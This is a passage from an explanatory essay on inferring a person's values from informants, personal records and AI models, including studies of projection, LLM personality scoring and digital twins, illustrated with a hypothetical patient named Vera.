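People who saw themselves as more moral than their informants saw them endorsed a range of moral principles more strongly. They may have been describing what they cared about, while the informants were describing how they behaved. If so, Vera and her brother could disagree about how moral she is and both be right, because she is describing her values and he is describing her traits. The pattern could also arise because some people like to claim virtue and do so on every questionnaire.

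### Projection

*Projection* is an observer's tendency to ascribe their own values or preferences to the person they describe. If Vera's brother loves tradition and says that she does too, he may be projecting, or they may really be alike. Researchers separate these possibilities by having both members of a pair rate themselves and each other. Besides self-other agreement, they then calculate two more correlations across many pairs:

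- *Real similarity:* the correlation between the two people's self-ratings.
- *Assumed similarity:* the correlation between an observer's self-rating and their rating of the other person.

For tradition, Skimina and Cieciuch found a real similarity of 0.15, an assumed similarity of 0.20 and an agreement of 0.51. When they held the observer's self-rating constant, agreement fell only to 0.50. The correction was never more than 0.02 for the other values, so observers clearly weren't getting their answers by describing themselves.

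Observers in Skimina and Cieciuch's data probably projected their own values onto the people they judged, although not much. Skimina and Cieciuch suggest instead that the assumed similarity reflected real similarity, because the two were about the same size. That doesn't quite follow, because real similarity averaged 0.09 across the nineteen values and agreement averaged 0.35. An observer who judged the other person that accurately and didn't project at all would show an assumed similarity of only about 0.03 (0.09 × 0.35), but the actual average was 0.13.

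Studies of traits have found much stronger projection, particularly for the traits closest to values. The highest figures come from studies that use the *HEXACO* model, which has six dimensions: honesty–humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Honesty–humility covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. *Trait-Specificity Versus Global Positivity* (Thielmann, Rau and Locke, 2022) reports pooled assumed similarities of 0.42 for honesty–humility, 0.29 for openness, and between 0.01 and 0.12 for the other four dimensions. *Assumed similarity in personality within intimate relationships* reports that couples in Denmark and China also project honesty–humility more than the other dimensions.

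Thielmann and colleagues point out that people don't project most on traits that are hard to see, such as anxiety, and don't project on every trait when they know nothing about the person. They would do both if they projected because they lacked information. Lee and colleagues proposed instead that people want others to share their values, and so project mainly on the traits that express those values.

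This would mean that closeness can both inform and distort someone's account of another person's values. Anijalg describes a study by Lee's group in which people assumed more similarity with close friends than with more distant acquaintances, on both honesty–humility and openness. Vera's brother has seen more of her life than her colleague has, but he may also have a stronger wish for her to be like him.

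Kind people tend to see everyone favourably. An honest person who describes a stranger as honest may simply be generous, and would have called the stranger reliable and creative too. To test this, Thielmann and colleagues had 2,287 Germans rate themselves and then rate the same ten strangers from mock Facebook profiles. Since everyone rated the same strangers, real similarity between rater and stranger could not explain differences between the raters. The researchers then removed each rater's general positivity from the ratings.

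For agreeableness, the correlation between self-ratings and ratings of the strangers fell from 0.17 to −0.03, so the apparent projection was just generosity. For honesty–humility, it fell from 0.19 to 0.14. But the results depended on which self-ratings the researchers used. With self-ratings from a longer questionnaire that participants had completed over five months earlier, projection of honesty–humility nearly disappeared (0.05), while projection of openness remained (0.12).

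In a second, more convincing study, 3,563 people each watched short videos of ten strangers, drawn from a pool of 200, and rated them on 30 adjectives. People projected more on adjectives that were more closely related to values, even after the researchers accounted for how desirable each adjective was. People therefore do seem to project value-related traits onto strangers, but much less than the pooled 0.42 suggests.

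*Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* (Cohen, Panter and colleagues, 2013) studied pairs who knew each other well. It found a moderately high tendency for people to project their own honesty–humility and guilt proneness onto the other person. Even after controlling for real and assumed similarity, agreement between people's ratings of themselves and the other person's ratings of them remained moderately high. An informant can therefore project a good deal and still have real knowledge of the person.

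### When projection helps

Projection can make an observer more accurate if the two people really are alike. Suppose the brother's attachment to tradition is two points above average, and he knows nothing else about Vera. If siblings' scores correlate at 0.50 and have the same spread, his best guess is that she is one point above average. If the correlation is 0.15, as it was for the Polish pairs, his best guess is 0.3 points above average. In both cases he should give his own values some weight without assuming that hers are identical.

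Projecting one's own values onto another person helps only a little unless the two people's values are very similar. For example, Vera's brother might make guesses from observation alone that correlate at 0.35 with her actual values. If siblings' values correlate at 0.15, adding his own values with the best possible weight raises this to only 0.37. If they correlate at 0.50, it rises to 0.57. Projecting may therefore make relatives more or less accurate when they choose medical treatment for a patient, depending on how alike they and the patient are.

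Projection improves guesses about people who resemble their families but makes them worse for people who don't, so an average improvement can hide a serious problem. A devout brother who projected his own values onto a sister who had left the family's church would describe her values badly. Informants matter most for people like her, because a system could guess a typical person's values without them.

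### Liking and halo

Observers can also misjudge someone because of how they feel about that person, which is a different error from projecting their own traits. Someone who likes Vera may rate her as kinder, more reliable and more open than she is. Informants are especially likely to make this error because researchers usually let people choose their own informants, as Helzer and colleagues did, and few people choose someone who dislikes them. Vera's system has the same problem if only people who were fond of her are willing to describe her.

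A *halo effect* occurs when a general impression of someone affects how an observer judges qualities they know nothing about. In a 1946 experiment described in the handbook chapter, Solomon Asch gave people a list of a person's traits that included either "warm" or "cold". People who read "warm" judged the person to be wiser, more altruistic and better-looking than people who read "cold" did.

Thielmann and colleagues' data show how much a general impression can affect ratings of moral qualities. Raters who saw the ten strangers as more honest and modest also saw them as more reliable and self-disciplined, with a correlation of 0.64. When the raters described themselves on the same scales, the correlation was only 0.23. Differences in how generous the raters were accounted for about 20% of the variation in ratings of honesty and modesty, compared with 8% for extraversion. An informant with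 years of evidence should rely less on a general impression than these raters did with strangers, but even a close friend may have to guess at someone's values.

Halo doesn't always increase agreement between informants. Helzer and colleagues point out that the correlations stay the same if every rater is too generous by the same amount. They fall if generosity varies randomly from rater to rater. Halo inflates agreement only when the people who rate one person share a favourable impression that the people who rate another person lack. For example, a charming nurse and a shy one might be equally honest, but everyone who knows the charming one could overrate her.

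A halo of this kind would raise all of a person's good qualities together. It would not make informants agree that someone is more honest than self-restrained, so their agreement on moral profiles is reassuring. Vera's system would also do better to ask her brother which of two good things mattered more to her than to ask how much she valued each, because it is harder for him to flatter her when both answers are favorable.

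### Stereotypes

Observers who know little about a person can still agree by relying on the same stereotype, as the judges did in Funder's video experiment. Anijalg describes a study by Delroy Paulhus and M. N. Bruce in which students who had never met talked in small groups for about 20 minutes a week over seven weeks. The average correlation between group members' ratings of the same person fell from 0.41 after the first meeting to 0.34 after the fourth and 0.32 after the seventh, even though the students had more evidence by then. The simplest explanation is that they relied less on shared assumptions as each noticed different things.

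First impressions of this kind can contain some truth. In another study that Anijalg summarises, David Watson asked 250 students to rate classmates they didn't know. Their ratings of how tidy or careless a classmate was, which a stranger can partly judge from things like clothing, had some relationship to the classmate's self-rating. Their ratings of how responsible a classmate was, which depends on things a stranger can't see, such as whether the person keeps promises, did not.

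Occupation and age are obvious sources of stereotypes about values. Someone who knows only that Vera was a nurse will probably say she valued caring for others, and someone who knows only that she is old will probably say she valued tradition. Both statements might be true, but they would be made about any elderly nurse, so they add nothing to distinctive accuracy. Several such witnesses would be no better than one, because they would repeat the same stereotype. A system can test for this by asking what the witness saw Vera do, since a stereotype isn't based on memories of her.

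### Hearsay

People also learn about each other's values by talking, so an informant may agree with someone's self-ratings because they are repeating what that person told them. Dobewall raises this possibility for happiness and life satisfaction, where he found an agreement of 0.55. He also considers the reverse, that people's views of themselves may reflect what others think of them. Either process would produce agreement even if the two people had made no independent observations.

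This kind of hearsay can be useful, because values are partly private and a brother may learn some of them only by being told. But if Vera told him that money meant nothing to her and wrote the same in her diary, his account and the diary are not independent evidence. Any mistake she made about herself would be in both.

Informants can also repeat each other. Suppose Vera's brother and her colleague met at the hospital after her stroke and spent an afternoon talking about her. If the conversation raised the correlation between their ratings from 0.30 to 0.60, the calculated reliability of their average rating would rise from 0.46 to 0.75. The system would assign their account much higher confidence, even though neither had learned anything new from Vera.

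## What can an AI read about someone's values in their own words and records?

Vera's emails and diary hold far more detail about her life than her brother or her colleague could remember. The first programs that inferred psychological qualities from such material counted how often a person used words that researchers had listed for each quality. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) mentions a dictionary of this kind for Schwartz's values, based on Facebook updates, blog posts, essays and book chapters. The method's weakness is that sentences with very different meanings, such as "I never miss church" and "I don't miss church at all", can contain nearly the same words.

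Other programs used behaviour, such as Facebook Likes. In 2015 Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell found that a model using people's Likes predicted their self-reported personality more accurately than their friends did. The test favoured the model, so this doesn't quite show that its descriptions of people were more accurate. The model had been trained on other users' Likes and questionnaire answers, and the test measured how well it could reproduce such answers. The friends had no such training, and their ratings scored lower when they reflected something the person wouldn't admit.

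### Asking a language model for a score

The simplest way to use a language model is to give it something a person wrote and ask it to rate the person on a trait. The model doesn't need a dictionary or a set of questionnaires to learn from. Researchers test its ratings by correlating them with people's self-ratings, as psychologists do with ratings by friends. Aidan Wright's group has applied this method to brief open-ended texts.

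Language models can do poorly at inferring personality from what people say. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) had three models rate the Big Five traits of 518 American adults from transcripts of interviews about recent emotional and social experiences. The participants also answered a ten-question Big Five questionnaire in the same session. In the main test, the highest correlation between a model's ratings and the questionnaire scores was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no model passed 0.15 on the other four traits. Telling the models to reason step by step didn't help.

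Random variation in the models' answers doesn't explain this shortfall. When Zhu and colleagues ran one model three times on the same transcripts, its ratings were highly consistent for every trait, so it was making much the same mistakes each time. One mistake was rating too many people as highly agreeable or highly conscientious. Roughly 100 participants had described themselves that way, and the models put nearly 300 more than that in the top group. Some of the shortfall comes from the questionnaire, which had only two questions per trait, and the models were small or are now old.

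A model seems to do better when it can choose what people talk about. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 people hold 20 short conversations with a chatbot. Each conversation began with a question about ordinary life, such as how the person had handled a recent mistake, and the chatbot could ask for more detail. A second model then scored the transcripts. Its scores' correlations with a 50-question personality questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. Matšenas and colleagues cite earlier work in which models scoring Facebook posts reached correlations of 0.29 to 0.33. But with only 33 people, a measured correlation of 0.46 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.69.

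Guided conversation might suit someone who can still talk for a while. Vera's system has to take her writing as it finds it.

### Chiron

The most ambitious attempt so far to build a model for this purpose is Chiron, which Ye, Huo and colleagues released in November 2026 (*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*). They further trained an existing language model, Qwen3.6, to score a person on 109 psychological qualities, including Schwartz's values, to predict that person's answers to new questions, and to imitate the spread of answers in whole groups.

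The scoring part learned from 53,073 records. About 3,500 were real people's essays or posts, paired with the writers' own questionnaire scores. Others were real questionnaires with some answers withheld, so that the model had to estimate the score instead of adding it up. The rest were artificial, either simulated questionnaires or first-person stories written by a language model to show more or less of a given quality. Another model compared 500,000 pairs of these stories and picked the one in each pair that showed more of the quality. The researchers then turned the results into scores, much as chess federations turn wins and losses into ratings.

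Chiron doesn't write its scores down as a chatbot would. When a language model has read a text, its internal state is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow pointing in some direction. Chiron first subtracts the average arrow for all the people it saw in training, because that average mostly reflects things such as the length and format of documents. What remains shows how this person's records differ from the usual ones. For each quality Chiron has also learned a direction, and the score depends on the angle between the two:

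score = *a* × cos(angle) + *b*

The cosine is 1 if the person's arrow points exactly along the direction for a quality such as anxiety, and −1 if it points the opposite way. The numbers *a* and *b*, which differ for each quality, convert the cosine to the questionnaire's scale. Ye and colleagues designed the system this way because developers train chatbots to give answers that people approve of, which may make the chatbots' written ratings more favourable and more moderate.

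Across five collections of real people's writing, Chiron's average correlation with the writers' self-reports was 0.390. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which read the same texts and wrote down a score, averaged between 0.320 and 0.353. One collection pairs Reddit users' posts with their Big Five scores, so we can roughly compare the results with the agreement that Connelly and Ones found for human informants.

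| Trait | Work colleagues | Three general models | Chiron | Friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.24 | 0.30–0.32 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Emotional stability | 0.14 | 0.23–0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Openness | 0.20 | 0.16–0.23 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.18 | 0.13–0.19 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Agreeableness | 0.23 | 0.29–0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

On every trait, Chiron's ratings agreed with people's self-ratings more than a work colleague's do, but less than a friend's. Chiron had a slight advantage because it had trained on data from other users in the same Reddit collection, but the result is still respectable for a rater that has never met the person. Agreeableness is the only trait on which all three general models did better than Chiron.

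None of this shows how well Chiron reads values, because the test covered only the Big Five, anger, anxiety, depression and empathic concern. Empathic concern is the closest of these to a value, but that score came from people's reactions to a news story, so it measured a feeling at one moment rather than a lasting priority. None of the real writing in Chiron's training came with a value score either. Chiron was trained to measure Schwartz's values only on the artificial questionnaires and stories, so it learned from another language model's idea of how a person who values tradition, for example, would write.

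Ye and colleagues ran one test on all 109 qualities. For each quality, they took a set of statements about an imaginary person and replaced them one at a time with statements showing more of that quality. Chiron's score rose after 99% of the replacements when the statements were questionnaire answers and after 95% when they were stories. So Chiron can detect clear evidence of a value. But the stories came from the same process as its training stories, and real people seldom provide such clear evidence.

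Chiron's predictions of what people do were tested mostly on questionnaires and surveys, which made up 23 of the 29 collections of data, rather than on everyday behaviour. Across all 29, it answered 50.4% of withheld questions correctly on average, against 39.3% to 41.8% for the three general models, and it came first in 28. On the four questionnaires it had not been trained to predict, its lead over GPT-6 Sol was smaller, at 39.1% against 37.0%. Much of its advantage elsewhere may come from having learned how people usually answer those particular questions, which would not help it predict whatever is unusual about Vera.

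The collection most relevant to values is the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about family, religion, work and morality. Chiron predicted 71% of its withheld answers and GPT-6 Sol predicted 70%, so special training made almost no difference here.

### A month of conversation

The study closest to Vera's case did measure values. Yun and colleagues had 20 people in their twenties chat with a bot called Day for about three and a half weeks on average. Day's instructions were to behave like a curious friend and didn't mention values. The participants sent it an average of 159 messages, about work, dinner, games and worries. Afterwards, they filled in the 57-question Portrait Values Questionnaire, and a model given their chats answered the same questions on their behalf.

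The model matched the person's answer exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Random guesses on a six-point scale would match exactly 17% of the time and come within one point 33% to 50% of the time. A stranger who knew only what most people value would also beat random guessing, so these figures are a poor measure of how much the model had learned about each person.

The results for separate values are more informative. Yun and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. The table shows their figures beside the correlations Skimina and Cieciuch found between Poles' self-ratings and ratings by a friend, partner or relative.

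| Value | Friends and relatives (correlation) | Model after a month of chat (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Tradition | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Wealth | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| One's own safety | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Obeying rules | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Caring for people close to oneself | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Humility | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Tolerance | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| A stable society | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Being dependable | 0.20 | 0.24 |
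| Public image ("face") | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Kappa, unlike a correlation, also falls when one set of ratings is too high or too low overall. Because of this, and because the sample was just 20 people, only the large differences deserve attention. The largest are for tradition and wealth, which friends judge well and the model judged badly. A bot learns about someone's churchgoing or spending only if the subject comes up, and only 6% of the 2,207 topics the model extracted from the chats concerned culture. The model did better than friends on humility, perhaps because humility shows in how a person writes as well as in what they write about. If this pattern holds in larger studies, combining a model's ratings with a relative's would be useful, since they are weak on different values.

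The participants also saw two unlabelled charts of value priorities, one from their own questionnaire and one from the model's answers. Fifteen of the 20 said the questionnaire's chart represented them better. Some of those who chose the model's chart had misread questions, and one thought Koreans like her tend to pick the middle of any scale.

Participants could read the model's reasons for each answer, and these show how it went wrong. One man had rated the security and stability of his country at 5 out of 6. The model gave it 2 because he supposedly didn't think about it, but the subject had never come up. Another rated wealth at 5, and the model gave it 2, partly because he had once told Day about a cheap but good kebab. The model gave a woman who described herself as painfully shy the top score for avoiding public shame, although she said she didn't much care what others thought of her.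 It had treated her shyness as a priority, confusing a trait with a value.

For another participant, who had also never discussed national stability, the model inferred a moderate concern for it from his taste in strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. This matched his own answer exactly. So the model could infer the value from indirect evidence, but it scored the value low when there was none.

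Across the group, the AI tended to overrate self-direction and underrate tradition. Yun and colleagues suspect that it learned this bias from its training data. The error would matter especially for Vera, because it would hide her unusual attachment to tradition.

The man who cared about his country's stability read the model's explanation and began to agree with it. A fluent account of someone's values can change what they say about themselves, so their approval is weak evidence that the account was right before they read it. Vera can't be persuaded this way, but her brother could be if the system showed him its conclusions before asking for his.

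### Which value does a sentence express?

Before a system can infer values from writing, it has to decide what each piece of writing expresses, and people disagree about that. Epstein and colleagues had 1,079 Americans, who had all completed training and passed a short test, rate how strongly posts from X expressed each of Schwartz's nineteen values. Each person rated about 30 of the 5,211 posts. One post said that not every disability is visible. Everyone who rated it thought it strongly expressed concern for equality and didn't express tradition at all. They split over whether it expressed humility, since some took it as a reminder not to be too sure about other people.

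Readers usually disagreed in this way. When two people rated the same post, the average correlation between their ratings across the nineteen values was only 0.20. This somewhat overstates the disagreement, because most posts express few values and a small change in one rating can reorder the rest. Still, there is little doubt that an AI often has no single right answer to learn. Readers differed most over humility, caring and dependability, and least over personal safety, dominance and wealth.

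Readers also projected their own values onto the posts, much as people project them onto each other. For eight of the nineteen values, including achievement, personal security and both kinds of self-direction, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to find it in a post. If Vera's brother went through her emails to help the system, he might well find his own priorities in them.

Without special training, GPT-4o agreed with readers slightly less than they agreed with each other (0.17). After training on the posts that people agreed about most, it reached 0.29, about as good as the average opinion of eight other readers. Epstein and colleagues then adjusted the model to each reader, using that reader's answers to 25 more questions, and it reached 0.33. A model can therefore describe fairly well how a sentence strikes people in general, or one person in particular. But nobody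 in the study asked the people who wrote the posts what they valued, so these scores don't show whether the model was right about the writers. A model tuned to Vera's brother would copy his misreadings along with his insights.

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, collected 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten basic values, and asked models to name the main value in each. Two models had supplied the answers treated as correct. At least one of two human readers agreed with those answers on 95% of the texts, but both agreed on only 61%. Across 20 models, the first choice was correct 68% of the time, and the correct value was among the first three choices 89% of the time.

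About half of the errors (51%) went to a neighbouring value on Schwartz's circle, compared with the 24% that each model's general fondness for certain labels would produce. That sounds harmless, but several of the errors ran mainly one way:

| Value in the text | Value the models named | How often | How often the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
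| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

The models' errors lean in one direction, so they accumulate over a long diary rather than roughly canceling out. Chetvergov and colleagues found that the models assigned 35% of the texts to openness to change (self-direction, stimulation and hedonism), when the true share was 30%. The models underestimated the conservation values (security, conformity and tradition) by three percentage points. When a model labeled a text as tradition, it was right 91% of the time, but it missed about 40% of the texts that expressed tradition.

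Suppose Vera wrote every spring that she had baked her grandmother's Easter bread. A model could label this as conformity, meaning she baked it to please her family, or as tradition, meaning she values the custom itself. The label matters once nobody in the family cares about the bread, because a system arranging her Easter would then leave it out if it had chosen conformity and include it if it had chosen tradition.

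The texts were short and unusually clear, and many of the models were small. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, got 86% right, so stronger models may make fewer of these errors. But the month-long chat study used a different model, a different task and mostly a different language, and its model also overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. It seems reasonable to expect the same bias in other models until someone shows otherwise.

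### One more observer

A language model reading Vera's diary is much like an informant. It sees only part of her life, interprets what it sees, and makes systematic errors.

An AI may tend to find some of whatever quality a researcher asks about. On the Reddit collection, all three general models rated users as more agreeable and more conscientious than the users rated themselves. On a scale from −1 to 1, self-ratings of conscientiousness averaged −0.22, while the models' averages ranged from 0.02 to 0.13. These errors look like flattery, but the models also rated the users as more neurotic, which flattery wouldn't explain. Asking which of two values a text shows more of would remove most of such a bias, just as it makes it harder for Vera's brother to flatter her.

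Models also make people look more alike than they are. The general models' Big Five scores for Reddit users varied only about 0.4 times as much as the users' self-ratings, and Chiron's varied 0.57 times as much. Some narrowing seems right for anyone who wants accurate guesses, although Ye and colleagues count it as a distortion and treat equal variation as the ideal. If guesses correlate with the truth at 0.28, which is about what Chiron achieved on these traits, the squared errors are smallest when the guesses vary 0.28 times as much as the truth. By that standard, all of the models' scores varied too much. The harm comes when someone reads a cautious score as a description of the person. A system with little evidence about Vera might give her a middling score for tradition, but it should not then assume that her attachment to tradition is middling.

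Ye and colleagues also cite earlier findings that superficial changes to a prompt can shift a model's scores. In their own tests, reversing the order of six statements about a person moved the general models' scores by 0.04 to 0.07 on average, on the same scale from −1 to 1. That is small compared with the models' average error of more than 0.5 when scoring real people.

Averaging the answers of several models would reduce only some of their errors. In the Russian test, some errors were specific to individual models, including one that mislabeled universalism as benevolence in 80% of cases. Averaging would dilute errors like these. But eight of the confusions, including the three in the table, recurred across the models, and averaging would not remove this shared bias.

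### What people have occasion to write

Even a perfect reader could only read what Vera wrote. What a record can show depends on what came up and whom the person was writing to. One participant who chatted with Day remarked that if she kept talking about her job, its impression of her would come only from her job. The model misidentified another participant, an extravert, as an introvert. She thought this was fair because their conversation had been confined to a chatroom.

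How much we can infer from someone not mentioning a value depends on how likely they were to mention it. Suppose that, during a month of casual chat, one in ten people who care about their country's stability would mention it, as would one in fifty of those who don't care. Then 90% of the first group and 98% of the second would not mention it. Not hearing about it should therefore multiply the odds that someone cares by about 0.92, which is far too small a change to justify lowering a rating from 5 to 2.

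Suppose Vera wrote in her diary how she spent every Sunday for twenty years and never mentioned church. Perhaps 5% of devout people who kept such a diary would never mention church, compared with 80% of people who aren't devout. The omission then lowers the odds that she was devout by a factor of sixteen. To judge whether she held a value, a system should identify the part of her life where it would have shown, and leave the question open if the records don't cover that part.

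The same reasoning applies to the intended reader. Suppose Vera told an elderly aunt in a Christmas email how much the family's customs meant to her. She may have meant it, but many people would write that to an aunt. If 80% of people who love such customs would write it, and 60% of those who don't, the email raises by a third the odds that she loves them. A diary entry that 40% of the first group and 5% of the second would write raises those odds eightfold. An AI that extracts "values tradition" from both and counts them equally ignores the most useful information it had, which is who each was written for.

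Diaries are also selective, because some people write mainly when something is wrong. Vera's entries about feeling anxious before her shifts might cover nearly every shift, or only the ones bad enough to write about. If her emails include the ward's rota, the system could check this by comparing the dates of her entries with the dates of her shifts.

More text of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Ten thousand emails to the hospital would show very precisely how Vera wrote to the hospital, but a few letters to an old friend could add more about her values. A list of the people she telephoned could also help, because her records don't include what she told them aloud.

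## Can a model built from someone's records predict their choices in new situations?

Even a correct list of Vera's values wouldn't settle which charity should get the forty pounds now that the hospice has closed. Her system could skip the list, give a language model everything it has about her, and ask what she would choose. The model would then act as her digital twin.

### Building a twin

The simplest way to build a twin is to put a person's records into the model's prompt, followed by a question and an instruction to answer as that person would. The records might be an interview transcript, a history of survey answers or a collection of messages. If most of them are irrelevant to the question, a search program can first pick out the relevant ones, which is called *retrieval*. For the question about the charity, the program might select Vera's emails to the hospice and skip her emails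 about the boiler.

The alternative is *fine-tuning*, which is further training that changes the model itself. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on other participants' interviews and survey answers, and on those participants' answers to the questions it would have to predict. The model could then apply what it had learned to someone new. This works well, but it requires first asking hundreds of people the same question, which nobody will have done for most of Vera's decisions.

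A twin can answer many questions without having learned anything about a person's values. If Vera once wrote that she would never give money to a political party, the twin only has to find that sentence to answer whether she would donate to one. It can infer other answers from facts about the person's life. Park and colleagues give the example of a participant who mentions being enrolled in school, which lets a model guess that they have no supervisor at work.

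Predicting a choice that the records don't mention is a harder and better test, because values are supposed to apply across situations. A twin that had learned how much Vera cares about tradition should be able to predict her opinion of a plan to merge her parish with a neighboring one, even if she never wrote about it. But it could also predict this correctly from what most churchgoers her age think, so researchers need to compare twins with models given only a person's demographics.

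Liwei Jiang and colleagues released an early benchmark of this kind, IndieValueCatalog, in 2024. They turned people's answers to the World Values Survey into short statements, showed a model some of one person's statements, and asked it to predict that person's position on other matters. Leading models at the time were right in 55% to 65% of cases. In the tests of Chiron, GPT-6 Sol correctly predicted 70% of withheld answers from the same survey, but the two tests pose their questions differently, so the comparison is rough. Researchers have become more careful about what counts as a good score. Several later studies ask people the same questions twice to see how consistent they are, and some use questions that no earlier survey contained.

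### A thousand interviews

Park and colleagues built an AI interviewer that talked with 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each. It asked for their life stories and their views on social issues, and it made up follow-up questions based on their answers. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. The researchers then gave Claude Opus 5.5 different kinds of information about each person and had it answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

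| What the model was given | Answers matching the person's |
|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| *The person's own answers two weeks later* | *79.5%* |

The study first became known for claiming that its twins were 85% as accurate as people are at repeating their own answers. In the latest version, the figure for twins built from interviews is 87% (69.4 ÷ 79.5). Demographics alone reach 76% by the same calculation, so the nine points of accuracy that the interview adds before that division are better evidence that the twin captures something about the individual.

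Some of those nine points come from answers that participants had more or less given in their interviews. Park and colleagues removed 27 questions that overlapped with the interview, but participants had still directly answered about one in ten of the remaining questions, and had given some basis for inferring their answers to about four in ten.

The twins did much worse when money was involved. Participants played five games for real stakes, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with both interviews and survey answers were off by 0.29 on average. Demographic twins were off by 0.27, and guessing the average choice for everybody was off by 0.28. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by only 0.21, so their choices had some consistency that the twins failed to predict.

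The twins tended to choose whatever earned the most, and more information about the person didn't correct this. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may show the values people express but not how they act on those values when there are real incentives. This is the most worrying result in the study for a system that has to spend Vera's money.

### Nineteen new studies

The largest test of twins on unfamiliar questions used people whom researchers had already studied in depth. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) had asked about 2,000 Americans over 500 questions each, including 279 on personality, 85 on cognitive abilities and 34 on economic preferences. According to Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, the original twins scored 71.7% for accuracy on held-out questions, or about 88% of people's consistency with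 their own earlier answers. But Peng and colleagues point out that those questions came from known experiments and surveys, which the model may have seen in training.

Peng and colleagues therefore ran 19 more studies, many of them new or unpublished, on the same people and their digital twins. The studies covered subjects such as privacy, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm. In this mega-study, the twins' answers correlated with those of their human counterparts at only about 0.20, which seems to contradict the earlier successes.

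The headline figures differ partly because they measure different things. Dividing the mega-study twins' accuracy (0.748) by the original participants' consistency (0.817) would give 92%, the same as Park and colleagues' best twins, even though the mega-study's correlation was only 0.20.

The choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, because Park and colleagues' best twins beat demographic ones by 12 percentage points, while those in the mega-study scored 0.748 against 0.746 for demographic ones. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) got a far higher correlation, 0.59 at best, using the same kind of calculation. They built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 other questions from that survey.

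Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the questions. A household survey asks many questions about the same parts of life, so some of a person's answers about their job and family are a good guide to the rest. In the mega-study, a twin had to use personality tests and a pricing exercise to predict, for example, whether the person it modelled would find targeted advertising intrusive. Correlations were also lower when participants saw different versions of a question. Using a different model made little difference. Peng and colleagues tried several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and no set-up got above 0.232.

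Even relevant information doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. Wang and colleagues suspected that many of the tasks they had taken from Twin-2K-500 had little to do with the information the twins were given, so they added a study of how American partisans think the other party sees them, where a person's own party is obviously relevant. In both sets of tests, twins could reproduce average effects but showed little about which individuals differed from the average.

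Correlations in the mega-study were lower for political questions and for questions where one answer would make people look good. These questions are close to what would be most useful to know about someone's values.

### Why 500 answers barely improved accuracy

Giving a twin 500 answers about a person makes it barely more accurate than a twin that knows only 14 demographic facts, but it can help show how people differ. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example in which two people with similar demographics rate how little control they feel they have over their lives. One answers 2 out of 7 and the other answers 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, and are off by one point each time. Twins with full information might answer 3 and 5, which are still off by one point each time but correctly show which person feels less in control. Something close to this happened with a real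 question in the mega-study, where the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555 while accuracy only rose from 0.892 to 0.907.

Both full twins in this example are one point too high, so anyone who knew how a few real people had answered could correct them by subtracting a point from every twin's answer. Wang and colleagues point out more generally that data from real people can fix an average error like this, but can't supply information about individuals that the twins lack. Vera's system could estimate its own average error by building twins of people who can still answer, asking both the people and their twins the questions it wants to ask Vera's twin, and measuring how far off the twins are.

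The twins also stay too close to the model's default answers. In the mega-study, the full twins were built from 500 answers, yet their responses were closer to a stereotype of the person than to the person's own. On a scale from 0 to 1, they differed by an average of 0.132 from the responses of demographic twins, 0.175 from those of a model given no information about the person, and 0.252 from those of the real person.

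Park and colleagues ran similar checks and found the opposite for their best twins, which agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic model 64% of the time. Twins therefore don't inevitably drift towards the generic answer, at least with a newer model and questions closer to the records.

Religion may be an exception. In the mega-study, twins were more accurate for people who attended services moderately often than for those who attended most or least often. In Park and colleagues' study, most gaps in accuracy between groups shrank when twins had richer information, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. If Vera was devout, her twin may be less reliable than average.

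### Answering for the profile

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, describe in more detail what twins do instead of answering as the person would. They used the European Social Survey, which asks about people's circumstances and includes a version of Schwartz's questionnaire. For each of 14,000 respondents in 28 countries, they gave two models a profile of 31 attributes, including the person's values, and had the models answer 15 questions on topics such as immigration, trust and religion.

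The models' answers correlated with the real person's at only 0.28 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini), but with the answer a typical person with that profile would give at 0.59 and 0.55. The profile accounted for 19% of the variation in people's answers and about 70% of the variation in the models' answers. The models therefore greatly understated how much real people with the same profile disagree.

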